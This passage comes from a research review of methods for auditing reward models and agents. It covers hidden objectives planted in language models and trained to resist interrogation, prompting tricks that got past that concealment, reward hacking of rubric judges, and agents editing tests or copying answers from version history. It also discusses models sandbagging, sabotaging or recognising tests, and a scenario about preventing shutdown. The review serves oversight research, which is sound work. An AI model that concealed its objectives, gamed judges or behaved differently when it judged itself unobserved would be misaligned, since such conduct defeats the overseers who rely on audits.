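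Across five reward models, combining several corrections raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a reward model can judge content rather than style, and by 18.0 points on a set of real user comparisons where style and preference conflict. He and colleagues found that one of the models, RM-Mistral-7B, favours padding and polish. The combined corrections raised its accuracy on the user comparisons from 20.3 to 56.1 percent, while fine-tuning on edited pairs raised it only to 35.3 percent. Another model's accuracy on the same set rose from 22.9 to 39.7 percent, which is still worse than guessing.

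These tests suit the method because in all of them the attractive style tends to belong to the worse response. The ranking step measures how much an attribute affects the scores, but not whether it should. On a dataset where longer answers are better, length would also rank highly, and the edit would remove useful information. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection, but it applies to the original data, not the new dataset. The attributes also come from a list, so the method would consider triple spacing only if someone added it.

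### What access each method needs

| Method | What it examines | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring chosen or rewritten texts | Any reward model | Scores |
| Probe and projection | A finished reward model | States before the last layer, that layer's weights, and contrasting texts for each named property |
| BiasReducer | A finished reward model with a linear last layer | The same, plus preference pairs and rewrites |
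| SAFER | A finished reward model | States at a middle layer, general text and preference pairs |
| SparseRM | A language model with a published autoencoder | Its internal states and about 1,000 preference pairs |
| SARM | A new reward model | The means to train an autoencoder and a reward model |

An outside auditor who can only submit texts and receive scores is limited to the first row. SARM and SparseRM replace a developer's existing reward model rather than explain it. The computing time is modest at this scale. Shi and colleagues spent about 15 hours on one graphics processor to train and read their autoencoder, compared with 150 hours for their reward models. But their reward models were small, and they say the method still needs testing on larger ones.

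### Labels come from examples too

An overseer who reads that a reward model favours "ethical considerations" relies on whoever chose the texts used to label that feature. In both SARM and SAFER, GPT-4o labelled each feature after reading texts that activated it. So someone still has to choose revealing examples, now for the feature instead of the reward model.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described this problem in single neurons of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often seemed to share one simple idea, although the neuron encoded something much more complicated. This happened partly because any one dataset covers only a small range of possible sentences, so the researchers recommended checking a label on several datasets. Zhang and colleagues took SARM's activating texts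 from a single dataset.

Some of SARM's labels look unreliable even on that dataset. A sentence about reusable code appears among the texts for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". A polite offer of further help is one of three texts printed for "ethical considerations", and that feature might respond to the courteous endings common in refusals.

In *SAFER*, two features' labels seem to contradict their scores. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature, 1472, as content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material, yet its score of +0.59 means it is more active in the responses that raters preferred. The feature may respond to text that names a harm while refusing to do it, but an overseer couldn't learn that from the label.

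The other case is feature 11702, which Shi and colleagues list among the unsafe features as "harmful or unsafe content". But GPT-4o's explanation and the human one both describe texts about avoiding harm. In one of the printed pairs, a user asks for tips on performing a backstab in a video game, and the rejected response refuses because this isn't a "safe or positive activity". This suggests that the feature may respond to moralising, which raters reject when the request is harmless. An overseer who trusted the name would expect the reward model to penalise violence, but it may instead penalise lectures about violence.

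Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgements with people's by having both rate 500 random features for relevance to safety. The ratings were identical for more than 80 percent of the features. But the people and GPT-4o read the same texts, so they would agree even if those texts gave a misleading picture of a feature. The ratings also wouldn't distinguish a feature that responds to harm from one that responds to lectures about harm, because both are equally relevant to safety.

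Probes have a similar problem, because the researcher chooses the two groups of texts. Suppose someone wants a direction for sound reasoning and collects 100 good solutions and 100 bad ones. 90 of the good solutions reach a final answer, but only 30 of the bad ones do. Suppose also that sound reasoning moves the internal state by 1 unit in one direction, and reaching an answer moves it by 2 units in a direction at right angles to the first. The group averages then differ by 1 unit for reasoning and by 2 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 1.2 units, for reaching an answer. If the researcher scales this difference to length 1 and uses it as the probe, an unsound solution that reaches an answer scores about 1.5, and a sound one that stops early scores about 0.6.

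The probe would still separate the two groups well, because completeness and good reasoning go together in these examples, and the researcher might conclude that the reward model recognises good reasoning. Length could cause the same mistake if the good solutions were mostly longer. Fein and colleagues limited this risk in their length test by using solutions that were all correct and differed mainly in how much they explained. Similarly, the researcher could compare only solutions that reach an answer.

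SARM's feature for calculations may have this confound too. Two of the three texts printed for it end with a phrase introducing a boxed final answer, so the feature could respond to calculation, to finished solutions, or to that phrase. More texts of the same kind would fit all three labels, but a calculation that breaks off before the answer, a boxed answer with no working, and a finished essay would distinguish them.

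Here, the internal feature has an advantage over the score because a researcher can read its activation separately for each text, while the score of an unfinished calculation also depends on its length, tone and correctness. The researcher can then multiply the feature's weight, as Zhang and colleagues did for safety, to see how much the feature changes the ranking.

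## Which methods find a preference that was planted on purpose?

Nobody has a list of what a reward model really favours, so an overseer can't tell when a feature has the wrong label or when a judge shares the bias that a search is meant to find. Researchers can get around this by training a preference into a model on purpose. An auditor who doesn't know what they planted tries to find it, and the researchers check the auditor's conclusion against the planted preference. This is the fairest test of an inspection method because it exposes methods that produce convincing but wrong explanations as well as methods that find nothing.

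Wang and colleagues planted preferences on a small scale by injecting biases into a reward model's scores. The larger tests plant them in a language model (the policy) instead.

### A model with 52 false beliefs

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favouring recipes with chocolate in them, even where it doesn't belong, and answers that give a country's population in brackets. They trained a language model on made-up documents describing these biases, then trained it to do whatever it had learned that reward models like, and to hide this objective. Four teams who had not been told the objective then investigated the model.

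*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the planted preference. Not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours, according to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026). One difficulty is that each odd habit is only a symptom. An auditor who notices chocolate in a soup recipe and a needless population figure has found two quirks but still has to guess that both come from a belief about reward models.

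Two prompting tricks sometimes got past the concealment. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. The other makes it continue a text that describes an assistant's strange habits and breaks off just before explaining their cause. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, report that in the original study the first trick revealed something about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples and the second in 11.4 percent. At 11.4 percent, twenty samples have about a 91 percent chance of including at least one that does so.

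Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes giving the game instead to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved it 13 percent of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised this to 42 percent. If the runs were independent and the pooling step always recognised a correct answer, pooling ten runs would succeed about 75 percent of the time. So either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling step sometimes missed a correct answer.

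Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning this game. But it had also used the game while developing the agents, so their success rates may overstate how well they would do on a new model.

### The open copy

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the planted model, built on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, so that other researchers could test their tools on it. They trained it in three stages:

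1. The model learned to predict the original invented documents about the 52 biases.
2. The researchers sampled several responses to each prompt, and a language model counted how many of the relevant biases each one exploited. The model then trained to prefer the two highest-scoring responses to the two lowest. Five biases were left out of this stage.
3. An automated interrogator tried to make the model reveal its objective, and the model trained to prefer answers that gave nothing away.

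After the second stage, the model also exploited the left-out biases more often, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. After the third stage, the interrogator got almost nothing out of the model, even when the researchers told it the secret. The two prompting tricks also failed on the copy.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model did better. The researchers ran the model with the planted preference on its own training prompts and looked at the twenty most active features. One of them fired where the model quoted a population, added needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. But the researchers had the training prompts and knew which behaviours to look for. In the ordinary Llama model, this feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who labelled it from ordinary text would probably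 have overlooked it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

### Training a model to report on itself

Two later methods train a small set of extra weights that makes the model with the planted preference describe itself. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) switch on these weights after the model answers, and a second "honest" persona reviews the answer and marks it pass or fail. They trained this persona on examples of many kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking, but none used the planted biases.

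The persona flagged 96.6 percent of answers that exploited a bias and passed 95.3 percent of clean ones. A version trained without reward hacking and related topics did about as well, at 96.3 and 95.6 percent. Without the persona, the planted model flagged none of its own biased answers. An ordinary Llama model that only read the answers flagged 46.1 percent of the biased ones, with 1.7 percent false alarms. So nearly half of the biased answers could be detected without any information about the biases, and the persona's advantage was in detecting most of the rest.

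The test used equal numbers of biased and clean answers, but if only one answer in a hundred were biased, about 17 percent of the persona's flags would be correct. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported results for the best of two to four wordings of the instruction that starts the review.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, ask for a description of the behaviour instead of a verdict. They fine-tuned copies of Llama to have known behaviours, such as always choosing the cheapest home, and trained one set of extra weights to make each copy describe its own behaviour. They used almost 600 copies to train the version for the planted model. With the extra weights, the planted model described 16 of the 52 biases in answer to 100 general questions, compared with 2 without them. It never mentioned trying to please reward models, so an auditor would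 still have needed to find the cause of the biases.

Methods like this depend on the model's self-reports being accurate. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that this Llama model's self-reports were unreliable, both before and after researchers planted an objective in it.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Diff Mining doesn't ask the model anything. It needs the planted model, the model it started from, and some ordinary text. At each position in the text, both models give every token a logit, a raw score for how well the token would fit next. Kocher and colleagues subtract one from the other:

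$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Here x is the text so far and v is a token. Suppose the text is "The weather in Paris is". The base model gives "sunny" a logit of 9.0 and "chocolate" −2.0, and the tuned model gives them 9.1 and −0.5. Neither model would write "chocolate", so reading their answers to this prompt would not reveal the change. But the logit for "chocolate" rose by 1.5, compared with only 0.1 for "sunny".

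The method records the 100 tokens that rose most at each position, then counts how often each token appears across these lists. The recommended settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 web pages, which gives 30,000 lists.

Christian and colleagues used essentially the same difference for their imaginary reward, but gave more weight to probable tokens to filter out junk. Kocher and colleagues kept the improbable tokens and relied on repetition, since a junk token that shows a large difference in one context is unlikely to do so in thousands.

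On the model with planted biases, "AI" was on 61 percent of the lists, "Kotlin" (a programming language) on 15 percent and "chocolate" on 12.5 percent. One of the planted biases is about Kotlin code and another is about chocolate. Each list holds 100 of Llama's 128,000 tokens, so a token would appear on about 0.08 percent of lists by chance. The top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, though the ranking also contained digits and words such as "for" and "with".

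The results also depend on the choice of text. With multilingual text, the words that came up were colour words, which match a bias about colours in Spanish answers. With school maths problems, the word "odds" came up, which matches a bias about expressing probabilities as odds.

An auditor can learn the topic of a preference from a token, but not what the preference is. "Kotlin" doesn't reveal that reward models supposedly dislike a particular kind of variable in Kotlin code, and "chocolate" could mean that the model favors chocolate or avoids it. The tokens do give the auditor a short list of prompts to try, and asking for ten recipes would settle the question about chocolate. This makes Diff Mining useful alongside methods that edit or compare responses, since those methods need someone to supply the right prompts.

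The table sets these results on the open copy side by side.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interrogation | Chat | Almost no admissions |
| Prompting outside the chat format | Raw text input | Almost no admissions |
| 100 general questions | Chat | 2 of 52 biases |
| The same questions with an introspection adapter | The weights, and many copies with known behaviours | 16 of 52 biases |
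| Diff Mining | Logits from the model and its base | Topics of at least a third of the biases |
| Split Personality Training | The weights, and examples of misbehaviour | 96.6% of biased answers flagged |

The rows measure different things. A topic is easier to find than a description, and flagging a biased answer is easier than saying what is wrong with a model that nobody suspects. Kocher and colleagues could also see the list of biases while they matched tokens to it.

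They directly compared Diff Mining with a rival method, Activation Difference Lens, on other models trained on false facts about baking cakes. Activation Difference Lens compares average internal activations instead of logits. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and an AI agent given them was better at guessing the training topic. Diff Mining still did better when the researchers diluted the cake documents with up to twice as much ordinary text.

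### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

AuditBench allows a broader comparison of auditing tools. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then trained each model not to reveal its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

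The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target and usually has one extra tool. At the end it submits ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. Each figure below is an average over 16 attempts on each of the 56 models.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
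| Writing the user's messages, with varied prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing how an answer begins, with varied prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated interrogator | 30.9% |
| Pushing internal activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools collected the model's behaviour on many varied prompts, and their advantage came from the helper model. Tools that read or change internal activations helped on some targets. On models that learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, five of these tools averaged 46.9 percent, against 40.2 percent for chat alone. With the stronger concealment training, they scored below chat alone, by 3.5 points on the models that learned from documents and 3.8 on the others.

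This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that interpretability tools were key in the earlier game, but the two tests used different agents and targets. The AuditBench agent also could not search the training data, and it used an off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder, whereas the one in the earlier game was trained on the planted documents.

With the introspection adapter from Shenoy and colleagues, the AuditBench agent reached 59 percent, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool in their comparison. The current version of *AuditBench* reports 58.0 percent for its own best tool, so the adapter's lead may be only about one percentage point.

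In one case, a behavioural tool revealed a planted preference by supplying the one kind of prompt that made it visible. Some of the models praise everything that Anthropic researchers show them and treat everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed this, and no internal tool did. But when the agent had the model write user messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent made the same claim in its own conversations, saw the model suddenly become enthusiastic, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

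### Good clues that the agent wasted

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. For example, it never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Sometimes the tool distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

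In other cases the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Some models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the transcripts showed a model becoming more and more excited as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

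These failures come more from the learner than from the evidence. Huang and colleagues had a similar result with passengers, who inferred a simple rule from scenes meant to teach a trade-off. A tool that shows a judge the right answer can still be poor at helping the agent or person using the tool to learn it.

### How the planting affects the test

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models trained with documents and milder concealment, and 22.2 percent on models trained with conversations and stronger concealment. On the second group, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

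The best tool's overall score of 58.0 percent also averages very different results. It scored 86.6 and 82.6 percent on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. All four groups are the same size, so it must have averaged about 31 percent on the models that had learned from conversations. Having a model continue raw text works well when it has recently trained on raw text about the secret. A real policy shaped by a reward model learns from scores on its answers, not from documents explaining its biases.

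Other tools may also be detecting the invented documents. When Kocher and colleagues sorted the tokens from one model into groups, one group consisted almost entirely of capitalized fragments from the documents' headings. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), which also compares a model's logits before and after training, recovers planted facts word for word, along with accidental traces of the program that wrote the training texts. The model with the 52 biases had been trained on many mentions of chocolate and Kotlin, so those words might have risen even if it had never acted on the biases.

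Planted preferences may also be easier to find because the training that plants them is narrow. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the changes behind planted behaviours are concentrated, and isolates them by keeping only the strongest direction of change in the weights. Ordinary preference training instead changes many habits slightly. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from pretraining. If a policy does too, it has the preference both before and after preference training, so comparing the two versions shows almost no difference.

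Shenoy and colleagues ran a similar test on their adapter. It brought out a planted behaviour in 22 to 26 percent of answers when the behaviour was new to the model, and in 8 to 10 percent when the behaviour was already in the model on which they trained the adapter.

In other ways planted preferences are harder to find. The researchers trained these models to withstand interrogation, while an ordinary policy that pads its answers does so openly. The AuditBench agent found flattery and self-promotion reliably through chat alone. Some planted behaviours also appear only in rare situations. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how often an auditor would find a natural preference. *AuditBench* does compare tools on several kinds of target, which shows which tools' success depends on how the preference was planted. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adds planted models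 that researchers designed to evade particular tools.

Most of these tests also lack control models with nothing planted in them. Every target in *AuditBench* has a planted quirk, so an agent loses nothing by suspecting every model, and it gets ten guesses. A guess that names a real but unplanned quirk of Llama counts as wrong. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared both harmless ones, but the three had not been trained to hide their sabotage. Kocher and colleagues report that in another game, where two of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tests, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

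### The reward model is missing

All of these audits examine a policy, so an auditor who discovers the chocolate bias learns what the policy does but not what any reward model scores highly. The 52 biases are false beliefs about reward models, and no reward model with those preferences exists. In the open copy, the reward came from a language model that counted how many biases each answer exploited.

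Most of the successful tools wouldn't work on a reward model because it returns a number. An auditor can't ask it questions, have it write a user's message or compare its next-word probabilities. The auditor can only score texts or read activations.

The same test could be run on reward models with preferences planted through their comparison data. Hahm and colleagues came close to this when they trained a reward model on data that taught it to favour the word "AI". Researchers could plant several such preferences, leave some reward models clean, and give them all to auditors who don't know which is which. The preferences would come from comparisons, as they do in normal reward modelling, so there would be no invented documents for a tool to detect.

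## How should examples of an agent's behaviour be chosen?

The auditing games mostly tested what a model writes in conversation. An agent also opens files, runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, sometimes for hours. An agent run is the full record of this work on one task. Like a car's path through a merge, it is a trajectory, but it consists of text, code and tool calls and is far too long to read in full. *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a post about software from the research organisation Transluce, reports that a single run can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. Reading 300,000 tokens at an ordinary speed would take about 15 hours. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

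Whoever picks examples therefore has to choose both the runs and the moments within them. The robot's rule still helps, because the best examples are those on which the overseer's guesses predict different behaviour. Suppose an overseer thinks a coding agent is equally likely to be trying to solve problems or only to pass the tests. On an ordinary bug, both kinds of agent write a fix, so the overseer learns nothing from the run. Suppose instead that the agent gets a task whose tests no honest solution can pass. If a problem-solver would edit the tests 1 percent of the time and a test-passer 50 percent, one run with edited tests raises the probability that the agent is a test-passer to 98 percent. The overseer needs to see only the few steps around the edit.

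### The scores that train agents

An automatic check, such as a test suite, gives every passing run the same score, whereas a chat reward model may add half a point for bold text. The check's typical error is to pass a run that exploited a loophole. An overseer who sorts runs by score will therefore find cheats and honest solutions tied at the top, and can tell them apart only by reading the steps the agent took.

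A step-level reward model scores each step, so that training can reward a good decision in a run that later fails. It has to score a step before its consequences are known, and the way developers combine the scores adds further errors. If they sum the scores, twenty mediocre steps at 0.6 score higher than ten good ones at 0.8, which encourages padding. If they use the lowest score, one sensible experiment that happens to fail can give the whole run a low score.

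For work that no program can check, developers use a language model as a judge and give it a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets criterion k, and 0 otherwise. If three criteria have weights 3, 2 and 1 and a response meets the first two, it earns 5/6, or 0.83.

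Unlike a single score, a rubric shows which criteria the judge credited, so an overseer can check them one by one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this for medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At regular points in training, they collected the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with a strong one. The most common mistake was to credit a criterion that asked for two things when the response contained only one.

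Those newly credited but rejected criteria are good examples to show an overseer, but they can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. On the medical questions, even when the policy was trained with the strong judge, judges given the rubric preferred its answer to the original policy's on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original policy's answer on 78.4 percent. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding.

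### A judge with a known bias

In real training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a setting where both are known. One judge scores an answer against the rubric. A second judge only checks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and the answer earns a bonus if it has it:

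$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b, \qquad b \in \{0,1\}$$

An answer that praises itself and has a clean score of 0.5 beats a plain answer with 0.9. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on instruction following and on health questions, with one of four biases at a time. They dated the start of the hacking to the first step where the average gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature favoured by the bias had both passed their thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

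Six of the eight runs produced hacking. The table shows when it began and the trained model's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task. For health, that benchmark was HealthBench, which the researchers also used for training. Training without a bias gave scores of 33.3 on instruction following and 47.4 on health. The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that did the task well.

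| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature was already associated with good answers, presumably because training reinforced the two together. Six runs are few, but this fits the finding by Hahm and colleagues that a keyword spreads when it correlates with quality. In the other two runs, the policy never exploited the bonus. The researchers suspect that blessings are too rare in instruction following, and the fixed format too rare in health answers, for the policy to find them.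 Triple spaces, which Skywork favours, may also be too rare.

These policies wrote single answers, so the experiment doesn't show how fast an agent would find a bias over a long run. But auditing a training log is similar to auditing a long run, because someone has to pick the revealing moments out of thousands of outputs. Wang, Hao and colleagues used a language model agent to do this. It saw the prompts, outputs, rubrics and visible scores, but not the bonus. It compared early outputs with late ones, guessed the shortcut, measured how often it occurred, and searched the steps in between for its start. The best version of this agent was off from the reference step by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 to 70 for general coding agents. Monitors that judged outputs without comparing different stages of training failed to raise an alarm in three of the six runs. A single self-praising answer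 can look like ordinary enthusiasm, so the revealing example is a pair of answers, one from step 50 and one from step 500. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison gives no false-alarm rate.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why a change over time in the gap between two judges' scores is more reliable evidence than a gap measured once. If one judge is always more generous, the gap is constant and means little, but a fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap widen during training.

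### Which runs to read

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives advice from several evaluation bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR. It suggests mixing random runs with deliberately chosen ones: runs that barely passed or failed, tasks where repeated attempts gave very different results, and successes in suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the agent found a shortcut. It also suggests looking at agents that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. Choosing these examples requires only scores, step counts and error messages, so it takes almost no effort.

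Transluce's Docent tool uses a language model to search runs for a behaviour the user describes, then groups the results. Transluce's *Docent Agent* also recommends comparing a failed run with a successful one on the same task. This comparison is the closest thing in agent work to a rewritten pair, since the task is the same and the agents' choices differ. In one such investigation, summarised in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The newer model ran out of time in 49 percent of runs, against 29 percent for the older one. Someone who read only its failed runs might have blamed its programming ability. Transluce also tells users to check whether the failures they find account for the gap in scores, which tests the explanation but can't show what the search missed.

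Other tools select runs without a question from the user. *Taxi* (2026) regularly reports surprising behaviour in runs since its last report, and *Transect* (2026) flags runs for review when a classifier's confidence, or the agreement between classifiers, is below 0.6. Both rules are likely to miss a long-standing bad habit that is easy to classify.

### Which moments to show

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, select single actions and leave it to a person to decide whether they are misbehaviour. A language model summarises each action in general terms, such as "searches for a function definition", and a computer places the summaries on a two-dimensional map where similar actions lie close together. For every point x on the map, the method calculates Δ(x), how densely one group's actions fill that area minus the average for the other groups. A group might be one model,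 or one version of a task. The method then picks actions one at a time by the highest value of

$$w(\Delta(x_i)) \cdot \min_{j \in S} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

where S is the set of actions already picked and w turns Δ into a weight between 0 and 1. An action ranks high if it is typical of one group and far from everything the reviewer has seen, so the formula has coverage built in, much like the robot's.

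The method revealed a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been deleted from software projects. The original code was still in the projects' version history, and some agents copied it from there. After the maintainers removed the history, one model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent, and four others lost about 12 points each.

Zhong and colleagues measured the effort saved by counting how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. The table shows averages over ten random subsamples.

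| Test | Full method | Without comparing groups | Without summaries | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Impossible coding tasks | 4 | 62 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, one model | 3 | 4 | 31 | 29 |

This is one of the few direct checks of a selection rule for agents, but it slightly overstates how well the method works. The researchers measured the rank within the group they already knew contained the misbehaviour, and a reviewer who didn't know would have to look through the other groups too. The method also works only if one group behaves differently. If every model copied from the version history equally often, Δ would be zero there and the method wouldn't pick out the copying.

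High-ranking actions are also unrepresentative. On SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, the model looked at the version history in only 2 percent of its actions, yet those actions were among the first that a reviewer would see. An overseer who reads ten of them needs to see that percentage too, or they will overestimate how often the agent checks the history.

Some behaviour isn't visible in any single step. If an agent repeats the same failed search for an hour, each search is reasonable on its own. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) therefore computes 31 counts and rates over the run so far, such as repeated actions and loops. The best example of such a failure might be one of the repeated steps together with the number of repeats.

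### When the summary leaves out the revealing step

Most overseers will read a language model's account of a run instead of the run. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent looked up the answer in a project's version history. The model rated the action as unsuspicious, calling it "a routine investigation step", and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit. A summariser that made the same mistake would mention the step in passing or omit it, and the overseer would have no reason to look further.

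The Hodoscope table shows that summaries also help, since without them the SWE-bench exploit was as hard to find as in random order. Summaries remove project names and other details that would otherwise group actions by project. But a summary may also remove the one detail that matters, and the action then appears among harmless ones on the map. A reviewer can open the original action behind any point, but may have no reason to open that one.

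Keyword searches can miss many relevant examples. When Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on a cybersecurity test, they read the transcripts and found that some agents had refused to continue. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught only a few of these cases because models phrased their refusals in many other ways. The choice of language model also "proved consequential" in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which checks whether a model's reasoning matches its answer.

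Making the summariser quote before it interprets is a partial remedy. The judge in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source auditing tool, first extracts passages from the transcript and then writes its summary from them. Anthropic's impression is that the judge invents far fewer details this way, but it gives no figures. The viewer highlights the quoted passages so that a person can check each one in context. The judge can still omit details, because it decides what to quote.

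### Auditors that build the scene

Reading old runs works only if the revealing situation has already occurred, whereas Petri creates the situation. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, and a language model plays the user, invents the tools and their results, and can go back to try a different approach. A judge scores each transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user, and people read the transcripts with the most interesting scores. Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios.

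The robot's algorithm chose from existing scenes, while an auditor writes new ones, so the scenes are limited by what the researcher can imagine. Anthropic says current models are not very good at inventing such scenarios from scratch. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, took over Petri in May 2026. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, an extension of Petri, generates scenarios from a description of a behaviour.

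Varying a scenario can help distinguish between explanations of an agent's behaviour, as editing one attribute of a text does. In some of Petri's scenarios, agents that found evidence of wrongdoing at a fictional company reported it to outsiders. Some also reported companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or releasing clean water into the sea. Anthropic concludes that the models were responding partly to the structure of the story. Without the harmless versions, an overseer would probably have believed that the agents wanted to prevent harm.

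The evidence that Petri's selection of transcripts helps an auditor is weak. Anthropic compared 25 combinations of auditor and judge and found slight signs that some judges favour models from their own company. In *AuditBench*, the agent that received Petri transcripts identified fewer planted behaviours than the agent that could only chat.

### When the agent takes the scene for a test

A language model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, so the example can mislead. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) addresses this with rewritten scenarios and a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together they produced a median drop of 47.3 percent in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. Suspicions that a model doesn't write down may not have fallen as much. The changes also made some opportunities to misbehave come later and among routine material,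 and some models missed them.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism without relying on the model to say whether it thinks it is being tested. They showed a language model an audit transcript beside a real one and asked which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would choose the audit half the time. For audits that tempted a coding agent to cheat on an impossible test, it chose the audit 4.6 percent of the time, rising to 32.8 percent when the auditor could use real system prompts, tools and code. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic version. That is mildly reassuring, but the researchers note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it, and 32.8 percent is still well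 short of half. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* goes further by running audits inside real coding products such as Claude Code.

Real resources weren't enough to make the audit pass for real use in every scenario. It almost never passed when the agent learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. After that scenario was rewritten, the audit passed 15.0 percent of the time, or 19.3 percent with real resources added. The judge was also suspicious of real conversations if they were harmful or strange.

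The situations that best separate guesses about an agent's objective tend to be unusual and high-stakes, and a model is most likely to classify such situations as tests. Records of ordinary use avoid this problem but contain few of these situations.

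## Do selected examples help people predict what a model will do?

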